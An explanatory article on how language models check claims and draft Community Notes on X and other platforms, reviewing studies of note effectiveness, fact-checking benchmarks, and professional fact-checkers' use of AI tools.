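# Language models as fact-checkers and note writers on social media platforms

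## Fact-checking on platforms before and after language models

Fact-checking on social media means testing a factual claim in a post against evidence and telling readers the result. Until recently, journalists at fact-checking organisations, platform employees and, later, volunteer users did nearly all of this work. Since 2025, language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, have done a growing share of it. The models that check claims can often search the web and examine images too. They draft the short corrective notes that appear under posts on X (formerly Twitter), answer users who ask whether a post is true, and help professional fact-checkers. Most of the research concerns X because it publishes the notes, their ratings and the code that determines which notes readers see.

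### The four steps and the people who took them

A fact-checker chooses a claim, finds evidence about it, reaches a verdict and explains that verdict to readers. For example, a fact-checker might pick out from the day's posts a video of an explosion with a caption that dates it to this morning, find an older copy of the video, conclude that the caption is wrong, and write a line or two with a link. Researchers call the two middle steps claim verification. The choice of claim matters as much, because a correct verdict is no help if nobody reads the post.

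Professional organisations were the first to fact-check for platforms. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside fact-checkers in 2016. These organisations usually publish their findings as articles. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026), such articles restate the claim, document several pieces of evidence and carry a date, while the notes that users write on X have at most 280 characters, rely on the post above them for context and sometimes cite no source. Such thorough work often takes days, and it reaches few people. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 study in which over half of US adults had never visited a fact-checking website, and a survey in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers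 were biased.

The platforms' own "trust and safety" staff formed the second group. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team at X that built the notes system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues described what they had wanted to replace. They said that staff and media partners commonly took several days to check a claim, that small teams could review only a limited number of claims, and that many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. Keith Coleman, who leads the product, has an interest in promoting this account, but outside researchers' figures on delay and distrust are consistent with it.

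Twitter turned to its users for fact-checking in January 2021, when it opened a pilot called Birdwatch with 500 participants on the first day. Their notes appeared on a separate website, and a note counted as valid if 84% of raters found it helpful. Twitter later replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Notes became visible across the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December, by which time the programme was called Community Notes.

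### How a note reaches readers

According to X's *Request a Community Note*, a guide page from 2024, anyone with a verified phone number could request a note on a post, at first up to five times a day. Contributors, the people enrolled in the programme to write or rate notes, saw an alert once enough people had asked. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the feature, found that top writers appear to have written notes in response to alerts on only 12.1% of the eligible requested posts, and that notes usually came before the alert.

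Next comes the proposal. A contributor writes the note anonymously, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, with optional tags for their reasons. The bridging algorithm turns those ratings into a score, and the score, together with some further safeguards, gives the note one of three statuses:

- **Needs More Ratings.** Every note starts here, and most never leave. Only contributors can see it.
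- **Helpful** (in full, "Currently Rated Helpful"). Enough raters who usually disagree have found the note helpful, so X shows it under the post to everyone.
- **Not Helpful.** Raters have broadly agreed that the note fails, and the public does not see it.

A note's status can change as ratings arrive. Reporters at the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) followed a note that became Helpful in about three hours and fell back to Needs More Ratings roughly a day later, after the post's author had asked his Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. When a note becomes Helpful, X notifies people who engaged with the post before the note appeared. Top writers can write a note about an image or video instead of a single post, and X shows that note on every post with matching media.

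Draft notes sometimes spread without being approved. In October 2025 an automated account proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of "No Kings" protesters in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of it circulated and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post that he later deleted.

Other platforms have copied the design. YouTube announced a test in 2024 and TikTok followed in 2025 with Footnotes; both were still testing in late 2026. The largest change came from Meta, which decided in January 2025 to replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with notes. Meta's notes can be up to 500 characters long and must include a link, and a contributor's ratings count only after the tenth. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page last updated in September 2026, the company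 has also begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. The company says it will drop its outside fact-checkers there only if the notes work well, and that it has changed nothing elsewhere. CJR therefore went too far when it declared in November 2025 that the age of professional fact-checking on social media was over.

### What a visible note achieves

Outside researchers have had to build comparison groups from public data, because X has not hidden notes from a random half of its users for them to study. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared the noted posts with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of posts without a visible note, chosen to match how the noted posts had spread before the note appeared. After the note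 appeared, the noted posts drew 46.1% fewer reposts than their controls. The reduction over a post's whole life was 11.6%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

Chuai and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. Their data cover 237,180 English posts on which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired each post that got a visible note with a similar one that did not, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups around the time of display, a method called difference-in-differences. Reposts fell by 36.3% in the first hour after display and by 67.4% in the twelfth, with an average of 61.2%. Total reposts over a post's first 36 hours fell by much less, with a mean of 14.9% and a median of 10.1% across the noted posts.

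The two estimates of the later drop differ by 15 percentage points, as might be expected from their different samples and comparison groups. Both could also be wrong in the same direction, because a note becomes visible once a varied crowd has concluded that the post misleads, and some readers may be learning the same thing from the news around that time. However, Chuai and colleagues found no meaningful difference in trend between the two groups before notes were displayed, and no drop in a placebo test. The main finding that a visible note cuts further sharing by about half looks solid.

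X's recommendation algorithm does not demote noted posts, so the drop must come from readers who decide not to share. Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded almost identically. People who had never interacted with the author responded more strongly than those who had (68.2% against 58.6%). Notes had less effect on political posts, health posts, and posts from accounts with many followers. For comparison, Chuai and colleagues cite internal Meta data in which warning labels on false election posts cut sharing by about 8%. Meta's own figure for labels combined with demotion was about 80%.

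Notes also lead people to delete their posts. X showed notes that scored at least 0.40 during the study, and a post whose note scored just above that threshold should otherwise resemble one whose note fell just short. Chuai and colleagues found that, at the threshold, the odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts with a visible note. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is, but an earlier version of the work also gave the raw shares. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reported that people had deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of the others. According to the University of Rochester, a separate study by researchers there and at two other universities found that posts with public notes were 32% more likely to be deleted.

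Being corrected does not seem to make users post less misinformation afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts and about 11.9 million posts for four weeks before and after a correction. After a first visible note, the average account posted as much as before (the estimated change was −0.1%, with a margin of under three points either way) and no fewer of its posts were misleading. The quarter of accounts that a GPT model had rated most misleading beforehand went on to post 10.2% more. To reduce misinformation on the platform, a programme therefore has to keep correcting the same accounts, which makes the supply of notes more important.

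### Too few notes, too late

The supply of visible notes is small. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, 36,082 posts received one over 614 days, or roughly 60 English posts a day. Many more posts had proposed notes that never became visible. The Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share of proposed notes at 10.9%. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, reports the same average for languages with more than 1,000 notes, with Polish at 5.83% and Dutch at 6.86%. Some of the notes that aren't shown deserve to be rejected, but most have no verdict. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes rated Helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024, which may discourage the volunteers who write them.

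Successful notes are slow to appear. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median visible note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but noted posts had collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes that appeared between one and 12 hours after the post cut its total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took 47 hours or longer cut them by 0.1%. Chuai and colleagues calculate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% instead of 14.9% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

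X's team disputes part of this account. Statistics that count each note once leave out the copies X places on matching media, which can appear within minutes. Baxter and Coleman also recalled a median delay of about five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, when professional fact-checks of some of the same claims came two to four days later. X has since sped up its scoring, and the published delays mainly cover the period up to 2024 or early 2025, so current delays may be shorter.

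*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health posts, found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for ratings to produce a verdict on the notes that got one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which covers all subjects, found that posts waited a median of 15.3 hours for their first helpful note, and that helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours from writing to Helpful status. Medians can't be added exactly, but more than half of the delay seems to come before anyone writes a note. A language model can shorten that part to minutes. But rating alone takes about as long as a post needs to collect half of its early reposts, so many corrections would still be late even if drafts were instant.

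### Models join the writers

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, a group of X team members and academics, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both people and language models should write notes, but only people should rate them. They divided a writer's job into selecting a post, researching it, weighing the evidence and composing the note, and said a model could do all four. They argued that readers would still trust the notes, because trust in a note depends much more on who evaluates it than on who drafts it.

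X announced AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first on 2 September. An AI note writer is an automated account, labelled as such, that proposes notes through X's public API. Outside developers can build one, and its notes go to the same human raters as everyone else's. In November 2025, CJR found that eight AI note writers wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled accounts in data up to March 2026.

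On 5 February 2026 X began testing what it calls collaborative notes. When a contributor requests a note, Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, immediately drafts one. Previously, requests waited for a volunteer to take them up. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a revised version is enough of an improvement to replace the old one. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that only contributors with "top writer" status could start a collaborative note at first.

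Raters have not kept up with the growing number of notes. Arora and colleagues found that between late 2025 and early 2026, the number of submitted notes grew 1.59-fold and the ratings per note fell by 35%. Li and colleagues had listed overloaded raters among the risks of their plan before the first AI writer joined.

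## How a model checks a claim, and how often it is right

Before drafting a note, a language model has to work out whether the post is wrong. Most systems turn the post into questions, search for pages, pick out relevant passages, judge whether those passages support or refute the claim, and then write an explanation. Models are good at this when someone has already published a clear answer, but much less reliable when sources conflict or the answer isn't online yet.

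### One claim, step by step

AVeriTeC is a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. For each claim, annotators searched the web and wrote down the evidence as questions and answers. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a November 2020 claim by the US congressman Morgan Griffith that the country had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years.

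A system first rewrites the claim so that it can be understood on its own, adding who said it, when, and which country it is about. It then splits the claim into questions. For one claim about falling US emissions, annotators asked what emissions were in 2007, when they fell, and whether they rose again after 2017. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators' verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system that left out the third question would wrongly call the claim supported, even if it found good sources and read them correctly.

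The next step is writing search queries. In a comparison on 20 claims reported by Akhtar and colleagues, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six, searching with a language model's questions found it for nine, and searching with human annotators' questions found it for 16. The model's questions date from 2023 and newer models probably write better ones, but the results clearly depend a lot on knowing what to ask.

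The system then downloads the pages and ranks passages from them. In AVeriTeC's 2025 collection, only 593 of the average 1,019 web addresses per claim gave usable text. Ranking usually combines keyword matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a passage can match a claim without sharing its words. Both methods can miss a needed passage when a claim depends on several. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Confirming it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last has almost nothing in common with the claim, so a single search may not find it. At this stage, the system can also pick up pages planted to mislead search tools.

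Finally, the model reads the best passages and gives a verdict. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, it reads at most eight passages. It marks each one as supporting or refuting the claim, gives an overall verdict and writes a justification. A program then checks that these parts are consistent. For instance, if the model has called a claim supported without marking any passage as supporting it, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

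Pavlíček and colleagues tested this system on 293 claims using Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. In one test, the system could search only a tiny collection of annotated evidence, so it nearly always had what it needed. It still got only 81%, 74% and 65% of verdicts right on the three sets of claims. It wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of those cases the complete evidence was among the passages it read. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33, and the checking program overturned the model's definite verdict in the other 18.

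In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned in writing that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A note based on the model's reasoning would have been right. When the team ran the same test again, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, even though the settings should have made the output repeatable.

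Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the model searched realistic collections (20.8 million Wikipedia passages, or the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim). Letting the model choose to search again for more evidence didn't recover the lost accuracy.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reasoning and search help, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and claims from the archive of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims from 2007 to October 2024. Each model was asked to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. It could also answer that it didn't have enough information.

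The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving the label that received it. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give at most about 0.17.

Given only the claim and the speaker's name, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models, though one of Google's scored 0.03 lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the two Google models with search did worse than without it.

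The curated evidence was a database of 24,451 summaries that GPT-3.5 had written of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, the system looked up the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model. This raised scores by 233% on average. GPT-4o reached 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.89, while the smallest Llama model gained only 0.26. The summaries also helped models that could already search, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.16.

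Search helped OpenAI's models more than the "moderate" gains that DeVerna and colleagues describe. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best setup scored 0.27 before it had the summaries. That setup was GPT-4o, so search alone must have raised its score to roughly 0.77. The weak results came from Google's models, which hardly seem to have used their search tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in 14 of 6,137 answers.

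The summaries helped more than search mainly because they contained the answer. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the matching article was among the top three for 96% of claims, so the model only had to recognise the claim and copy the label. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching article in 46% of its answers, and in many of the rest it relied on other sources or its own memory. The experiment is therefore a good test of matching a post to an existing fact-check, which is useful because false claims keep coming back. It doesn't test how well the models would do with excellent evidence on a claim that nobody has rated.

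The search models mostly cited reputable sites. Stanford reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. The sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models, their search tools or the range of sources available.

All 15 models are now old, but newer ones have been tested on parts of the task. In an appendix to their study of corrected users, Chuai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. With a cut-off they chose from the same data, the model caught 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims but recognised only 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones. Its macro F1 was 0.725 on two classes, which is much easier than sorting claims into six. Studies often use models older than GPT-5.4. The closed models in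 *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), a fact-checking paper from October, were still GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### Is the problem finding evidence or judging it?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough and mainly lack access to the right information. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, also blame retrieval. When they replaced the passages the systems had retrieved with the annotators' evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Poor evidence could even make results worse, as on a set of social media posts about climate, where the language models they tested did worse with retrieved passages than with the claim alone.

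Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, came to the opposite conclusion with newer models. On questions whose answers change over time, GPT-5.4 with search got 70.1% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. For the two best models, most failures came after the search had succeeded. The model answered correctly when given only the relevant pages, but incorrectly when it also saw the other search results. For example, a search for who has the most Album of the Year wins might return an old page naming two sound engineers who were tied at the time, and a newer page naming Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. The study tested question answering, not fact-checking. Some of the questions came from a set that experts had refined until leading models failed, so the percentages are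 lower than everyday use would give.

The two sides tested different conditions. When the evidence is clean, the best models rarely misjudge it. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2026 competition on scientific claims, which supplied the evidence, scored 96.2% on the development data. The entry combined several models, of which GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest. A search on a current political story returns a mix of old versions, results that nearly match and partisan accounts, so a better search engine would solve only part of the problem.

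### Scores on open-web claims

Competitions based on AVeriTeC come closest to what a note writer has to do, because systems must find evidence among web pages as well as give a verdict. The four possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. A correct verdict counts only if the system also submits adequate evidence. In 2025, a language model judged adequacy by splitting the annotators' evidence into single facts and checking what share of them the system's evidence supported. If the share was half or less, the system scored zero on that claim.

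| Competition | Test claims | Models | How organisers checked the evidence | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, text | 1,215 | Mostly large closed models | Word overlap with the annotators' evidence | 63% |
| 2025, text | 1,000 | Open models on one graphics card, one minute per claim | A model checks facts; more than 50% needed | 33.2% |
| 2026, images and text | 352 | Any, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | A model compares text and images; 30% needed | 54.6% |

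The 63% in the table, reported by Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, comes from an older scoring rule that turned out to have almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. The table therefore doesn't show that performance fell and then recovered. The rule also affects who wins: *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists the five leading systems of 2025 under both rules, and the one with the best score under the old rule came fifth under the new one. A system can score zero on a claim even if it reaches the right verdict, because it used a different but perfectly good source, so the winner's 33.2% doesn't mean it was wrong about two thirds of the claims.

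The 2026 competition moved to claims that combine text and images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of online claims involve media as well as text. The usual tool is reverse image search, which finds other pages with the same picture and can show that a photograph presented as new is years old. The original fact-checkers had used it on 67% of the test claims. One search engine often finds no such page, so Cao and colleagues recommend using several.

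The winner, a team called HUMANE, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 54.6%. The runner-up used the newer Gemini 3 Pro and scored 53.7%, a difference of three claims. The third-place system, which *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes, scored 34.7% with only one call to the model per claim and one reverse image search per picture. Small gaps in these scores mean little because the automatic scorer agreed only weakly with people. On how well a system's evidence covered the annotators' evidence, the scorer's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings, compared with 0.50 between two people. For the winner's evidence, the correlation between the scorer and people was close to zero.

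Systems do poorly under every scoring rule at recognizing when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. No system in 2025 scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and the 2026 winner scored zero on the first group. Both labels are rare in the data, so never using them lowers a system's score only slightly. But "nobody knows yet" is often the correct response to a viral post, and a confident guess could put a false correction under a true post.

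### Problems with the answer key

All these scores treat the human verdict as correct, although people sometimes disagree about verdicts. For the 2025 AVeriTeC test, one annotator gave a verdict, and a second gave their own after seeing only the evidence. If the two differed, a new pair repeated the process, and if that pair also differed, the organisers dropped the claim. The test therefore leaves out the claims that people found hardest to agree on. To qualify, an annotator had to match only half of the reference verdicts in training.

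The labels are also coarse. In *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, Abels (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT on 40 of PolitiFact's claims, and it matched PolitiFact's rating half of the time. One claim was that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops. PolitiFact rated it Mostly True because he had ordered an earlier form of inoculation, while ChatGPT called it False because vaccines didn't exist yet. Both ratings rest on the same facts, but macro F1 counts the disagreement as an error. If PolitiFact's rating is Half True, macro F1 also treats an answer of Mostly True as no better than Pants on Fire. DeVerna and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only options were true and false. With all six labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the label.

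Most of the claims in these tests are false, which inflates the score of a model that tends to call claims false. In the AVeriTeC sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%, one point more than their system did. Usmanova and colleagues found that the most accurate model on the climate posts, at 62%, was a small one that used no evidence. It had presumably learned which wordings tend to go with which label.

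A model may also have memorised the outcome of an old claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts that said the virus was manufactured in one, and in May 2021 it allowed them again as the idea gained serious attention. To test for memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then masked the names in the claims. Masking reduced the share of true claims that the model recognised from 42% to 13%. Memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because masking also makes some claims impossible to check, such as a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. Including evidence from after the claim's date raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%, and the researchers attributed half of that gain to hindsight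 itself. On a second benchmark, later evidence made almost no difference.

The main results probably don't come from models remembering their training data. The models DeVerna and colleagues tested did badly unaided, even though many of the claims were more than ten years old. In the 2026 image competition, the winner scored 73% on claims from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends, and 53% on earlier ones, though only 22 claims were that recent.

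### What 95% accuracy means on a real feed

Benchmarks consist of claims that somebody thought worth checking. Most posts don't contain such claims, so an accuracy figure means something different when a model checks ordinary posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker reads 10,000 posts and is right about 95% of the false ones and 95% of the true ones.

| Share of posts that are false | False posts it flags | True posts it flags by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
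|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 28% |
| 30% | 2,850 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 89% |

When 2% of posts are false, almost three quarters of the checker's flags land on true posts. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same feed. If the checker wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true posts, 79% of its flags would be right. Another way to improve the results is to check only posts that are already under suspicion, as in the second row, where the same checker does well. User requests are one way to find such posts, and human raters can catch some of the remaining mistakes.

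GPT-5.4's results on PolitiFact claims show the same effect with real error rates. About 91% of those claims were false or mostly false, and about 96% of the model's flags were right. With the same error rates on a feed where 2% of posts are false, only about 5% of its flags would be right. The real figure would be higher, because PolitiFact usually checks a true claim only if it sounds doubtful, and most true posts are easier to recognise. Still, applying a benchmark's accuracy figure to a platform requires knowing how many of the platform's posts are false.

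### When there is nothing to find

Better reasoning doesn't help if the evidence doesn't exist yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly evidence appears. A model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and human reviewers judged whether the available evidence could settle each one. It could not settle 3,698 of them three days before the headline date, 1,598 on the day itself, and 1,489 three days later. The model had made 1,473 claims ambiguous on purpose, so only about 125 others could not be settled on the day of the headline.

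However, every event in the set had already made the news, and the test uses three-day steps, which are too coarse for posts that do much of their spreading within hours. Many rumours also concern something too small for a news story, such as a video of one ballot worker. The benchmarks provide little information about such cases because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), all the standard ones provide clean and complete evidence.

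*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI note writer for X that often can't open the sources it needs. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built the bot to look for requests about US elections. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters. Questions about polling hours or voter identification should be easy because official sites publish the answers, but state and local government sites often block automated visitors, as do social platforms. An election official may explain an incident in a public Facebook post, but the bot can't use the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. The bot could read posts on X only if DiResta paid for access.

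In the 2026 image competition, HUMANE replaced the organisers' simple download tool with an automated web browser and recovered 24.4% more text for checking the written part of the claims. Such a browser helps with pages that load badly, but not with sites whose owners block bots.

Rumours about a particular incident are even harder to check. DiResta notes that some of them turn out to be true, and that someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate and explain what happened. On Election Day those people are busy running the election. In 2020 the federal agency CISA, which was in touch with local officials, ran a Rumor Control site that answered viral allegations quickly, and a bot could have used the site as a source. Without such a source, the right verdict is "not enough evidence", which systems in the AVeriTeC competitions almost never got right.

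## What models do for professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers mostly use language models for supporting tasks and reach the verdicts themselves. Models transcribe broadcasts, pick out checkable claims, spot repeats of old false claims, and help with translation and editing. Fact-checkers decide what to investigate, phone the officials who know what happened, and choose what to publish.

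### From 300,000 sentences to a short list

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been building such a system for about a decade. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reports that the system processes more than 300,000 sentences a day from news sites, social media, podcasts, video and radio, transcribing the spoken ones first.

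Most of these sentences contain nothing to check. In 2019 Full Fact's engineers trained BERT, a Google language model that analyses text but doesn't write it, to sort sentences by type, using tens of thousands of human annotations. *Bad information ruins lives* (2021), a Full Fact slide presentation, says the system used ten labels and puts the checkable share of claims at only 30%. The system removes predictions, for instance, because nobody can verify them. Full Fact says this labelling cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

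The system then looks for new statements that repeat a claim a fact-checker has already checked, which is called claim matching. A match saves a lot of work because the research already exists, but News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* reports that the system compares 10 million pairs of sentences a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. If it wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false matches a day. Two sentences can also have the same meaning but different verdicts, since a claim that unemployment is falling may be false in March and true in July.

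Since about 2023, Full Fact has added larger generative models, which catch paraphrases that the older methods missed and estimate how much harm a claim could do. Full Fact gives them questions they can answer from the text provided. *How AI can help fact checkers*, published by Full Fact, gives as examples who is claiming what in an article and whether two claims mean essentially the same thing. The charity never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it thinks no model can answer that reliably. This policy was easier to defend before models could search the web. But the AVeriTeC results showed that a model may still guess when the evidence is insufficient, which is unacceptable in fact-checking.

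Full Fact's harm score combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. The method draws on work by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check, who studied falsehoods that led to violence, such as WhatsApp hoaxes about child kidnappers that led to lynchings in India. The score comes close to breaking Full Fact's rule, because a model can't estimate how wrong a claim is without some view of the truth. However, a mistake only moves a claim up or down a list that an editor reads. The main danger is that a harmful claim scores too low and nobody looks at it.

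By November 2025, more than 40 fact-checking organisations in over 30 countries had used Full Fact's tools. Full Fact was inviting local and national American newsrooms to try them before the 2026 midterm elections, with subsidised licences and short training sessions. Users see claims on a web dashboard with links to the original clips or posts, and can get an alert when a debunked statement resurfaces. This would help a newsroom that can't pay someone to follow every broadcast. It's hard to tell how many important claims the tools miss. Full Fact says in its slides that automatic detection increased the number of claims detected a thousandfold, but that figure measures only volume.

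### Squash and the shortage of fact-checks

Duke University's Reporters' Lab built an experimental system, Squash, to show viewers a relevant fact-check seconds after a politician made a claim. According to *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021), Google's cloud service transcribed the speech, and a filter called ClaimBuster kept the sentences that looked like factual claims. A search engine then looked for a similar claim among published fact-checks, and Squash displayed a summary of the best match for 15 seconds.

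Each step sometimes failed. The transcript had "armpit sweat" where a former governor of Iowa had mentioned a powerful storm that swept through the state. Squash matched a sentence by President Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years". During the State of the Union address in February 2020, Squash displayed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones. The team then built a tool that let a human editor choose the best match or reject them all.

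Today's models would avoid most of these mistakes, since they transcribe speech better and don't have to match claims by shared words. They could not fix the problem Adair called the most frustrating, that Squash often had nothing to show. During one news conference by President Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. Adair's team estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on one candidate, across many topics, and there were far too few for state and local politicians. When no fact-check appeared, some of the 16 viewers in an early test assumed that the statement must be true.

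### How fact-checkers use the tools

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) gives the broadest picture of what newsrooms do with AI. The network (IFCN), which holds its members to a code of principles, surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026. They made up 77.5% of its members. Some answers had changed considerably in a year:

| Share of organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
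|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI at all | 20% | 5.1% |
| Have formal guidelines for using AI | 32% | 50.4% |
| Expect AI to play a supporting role over the next three years | 66.9% | 73% |
| Expect AI to take the lead | 12.9% | 5.8% |

Fact-checkers use AI more than before, but fewer of them expect it to take over. They used it most often for research or information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%). Only 30.7% used it for writing or editing. They named ethical or editorial concerns most often as a barrier (54%), ahead of high costs (48.9%) and a lack of reliable tools (44.5%).

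The IFCN found that 40% of organisations tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, while another 51.5% said the question didn't apply to them. More than four in five of the organisations it did apply to therefore tell their readers, so the IFCN's conclusion that openness lagged behind internal policy seems too harsh.

Interviews help explain why fact-checkers still decide the verdict themselves. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024. Six described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. One, a Ukrainian journalist, got wrong answers when she asked ChatGPT about public figures in her country. Chatbots were more useful for extracting information from long documents that the fact-checkers had already chosen. The interviewees wanted primary sources as evidence, such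 as court documents or raw statistics, while automated systems tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks.

Several interviewees found a confidence score unhelpful without an explanation. One asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Another said a score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. The fact-checkers also wanted to know which sources a tool had searched, which search terms it had used, and why it had chosen its evidence. Their own articles have to let readers repeat the check, and a Polish fact-checker said her organisation avoided paid AI-detection tools for that reason.

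Ten people is a small sample, and the chatbots they had tried are now old. Current chatbots usually link to their sources, which meets part of the demand. Other complaints had little to do with reasoning. A Nigerian journalist could not afford the premium version of one tool and found that most tools didn't understand his accent. In the 2026 survey, 36.5% of organisations still named poor support for languages other than English as a barrier.

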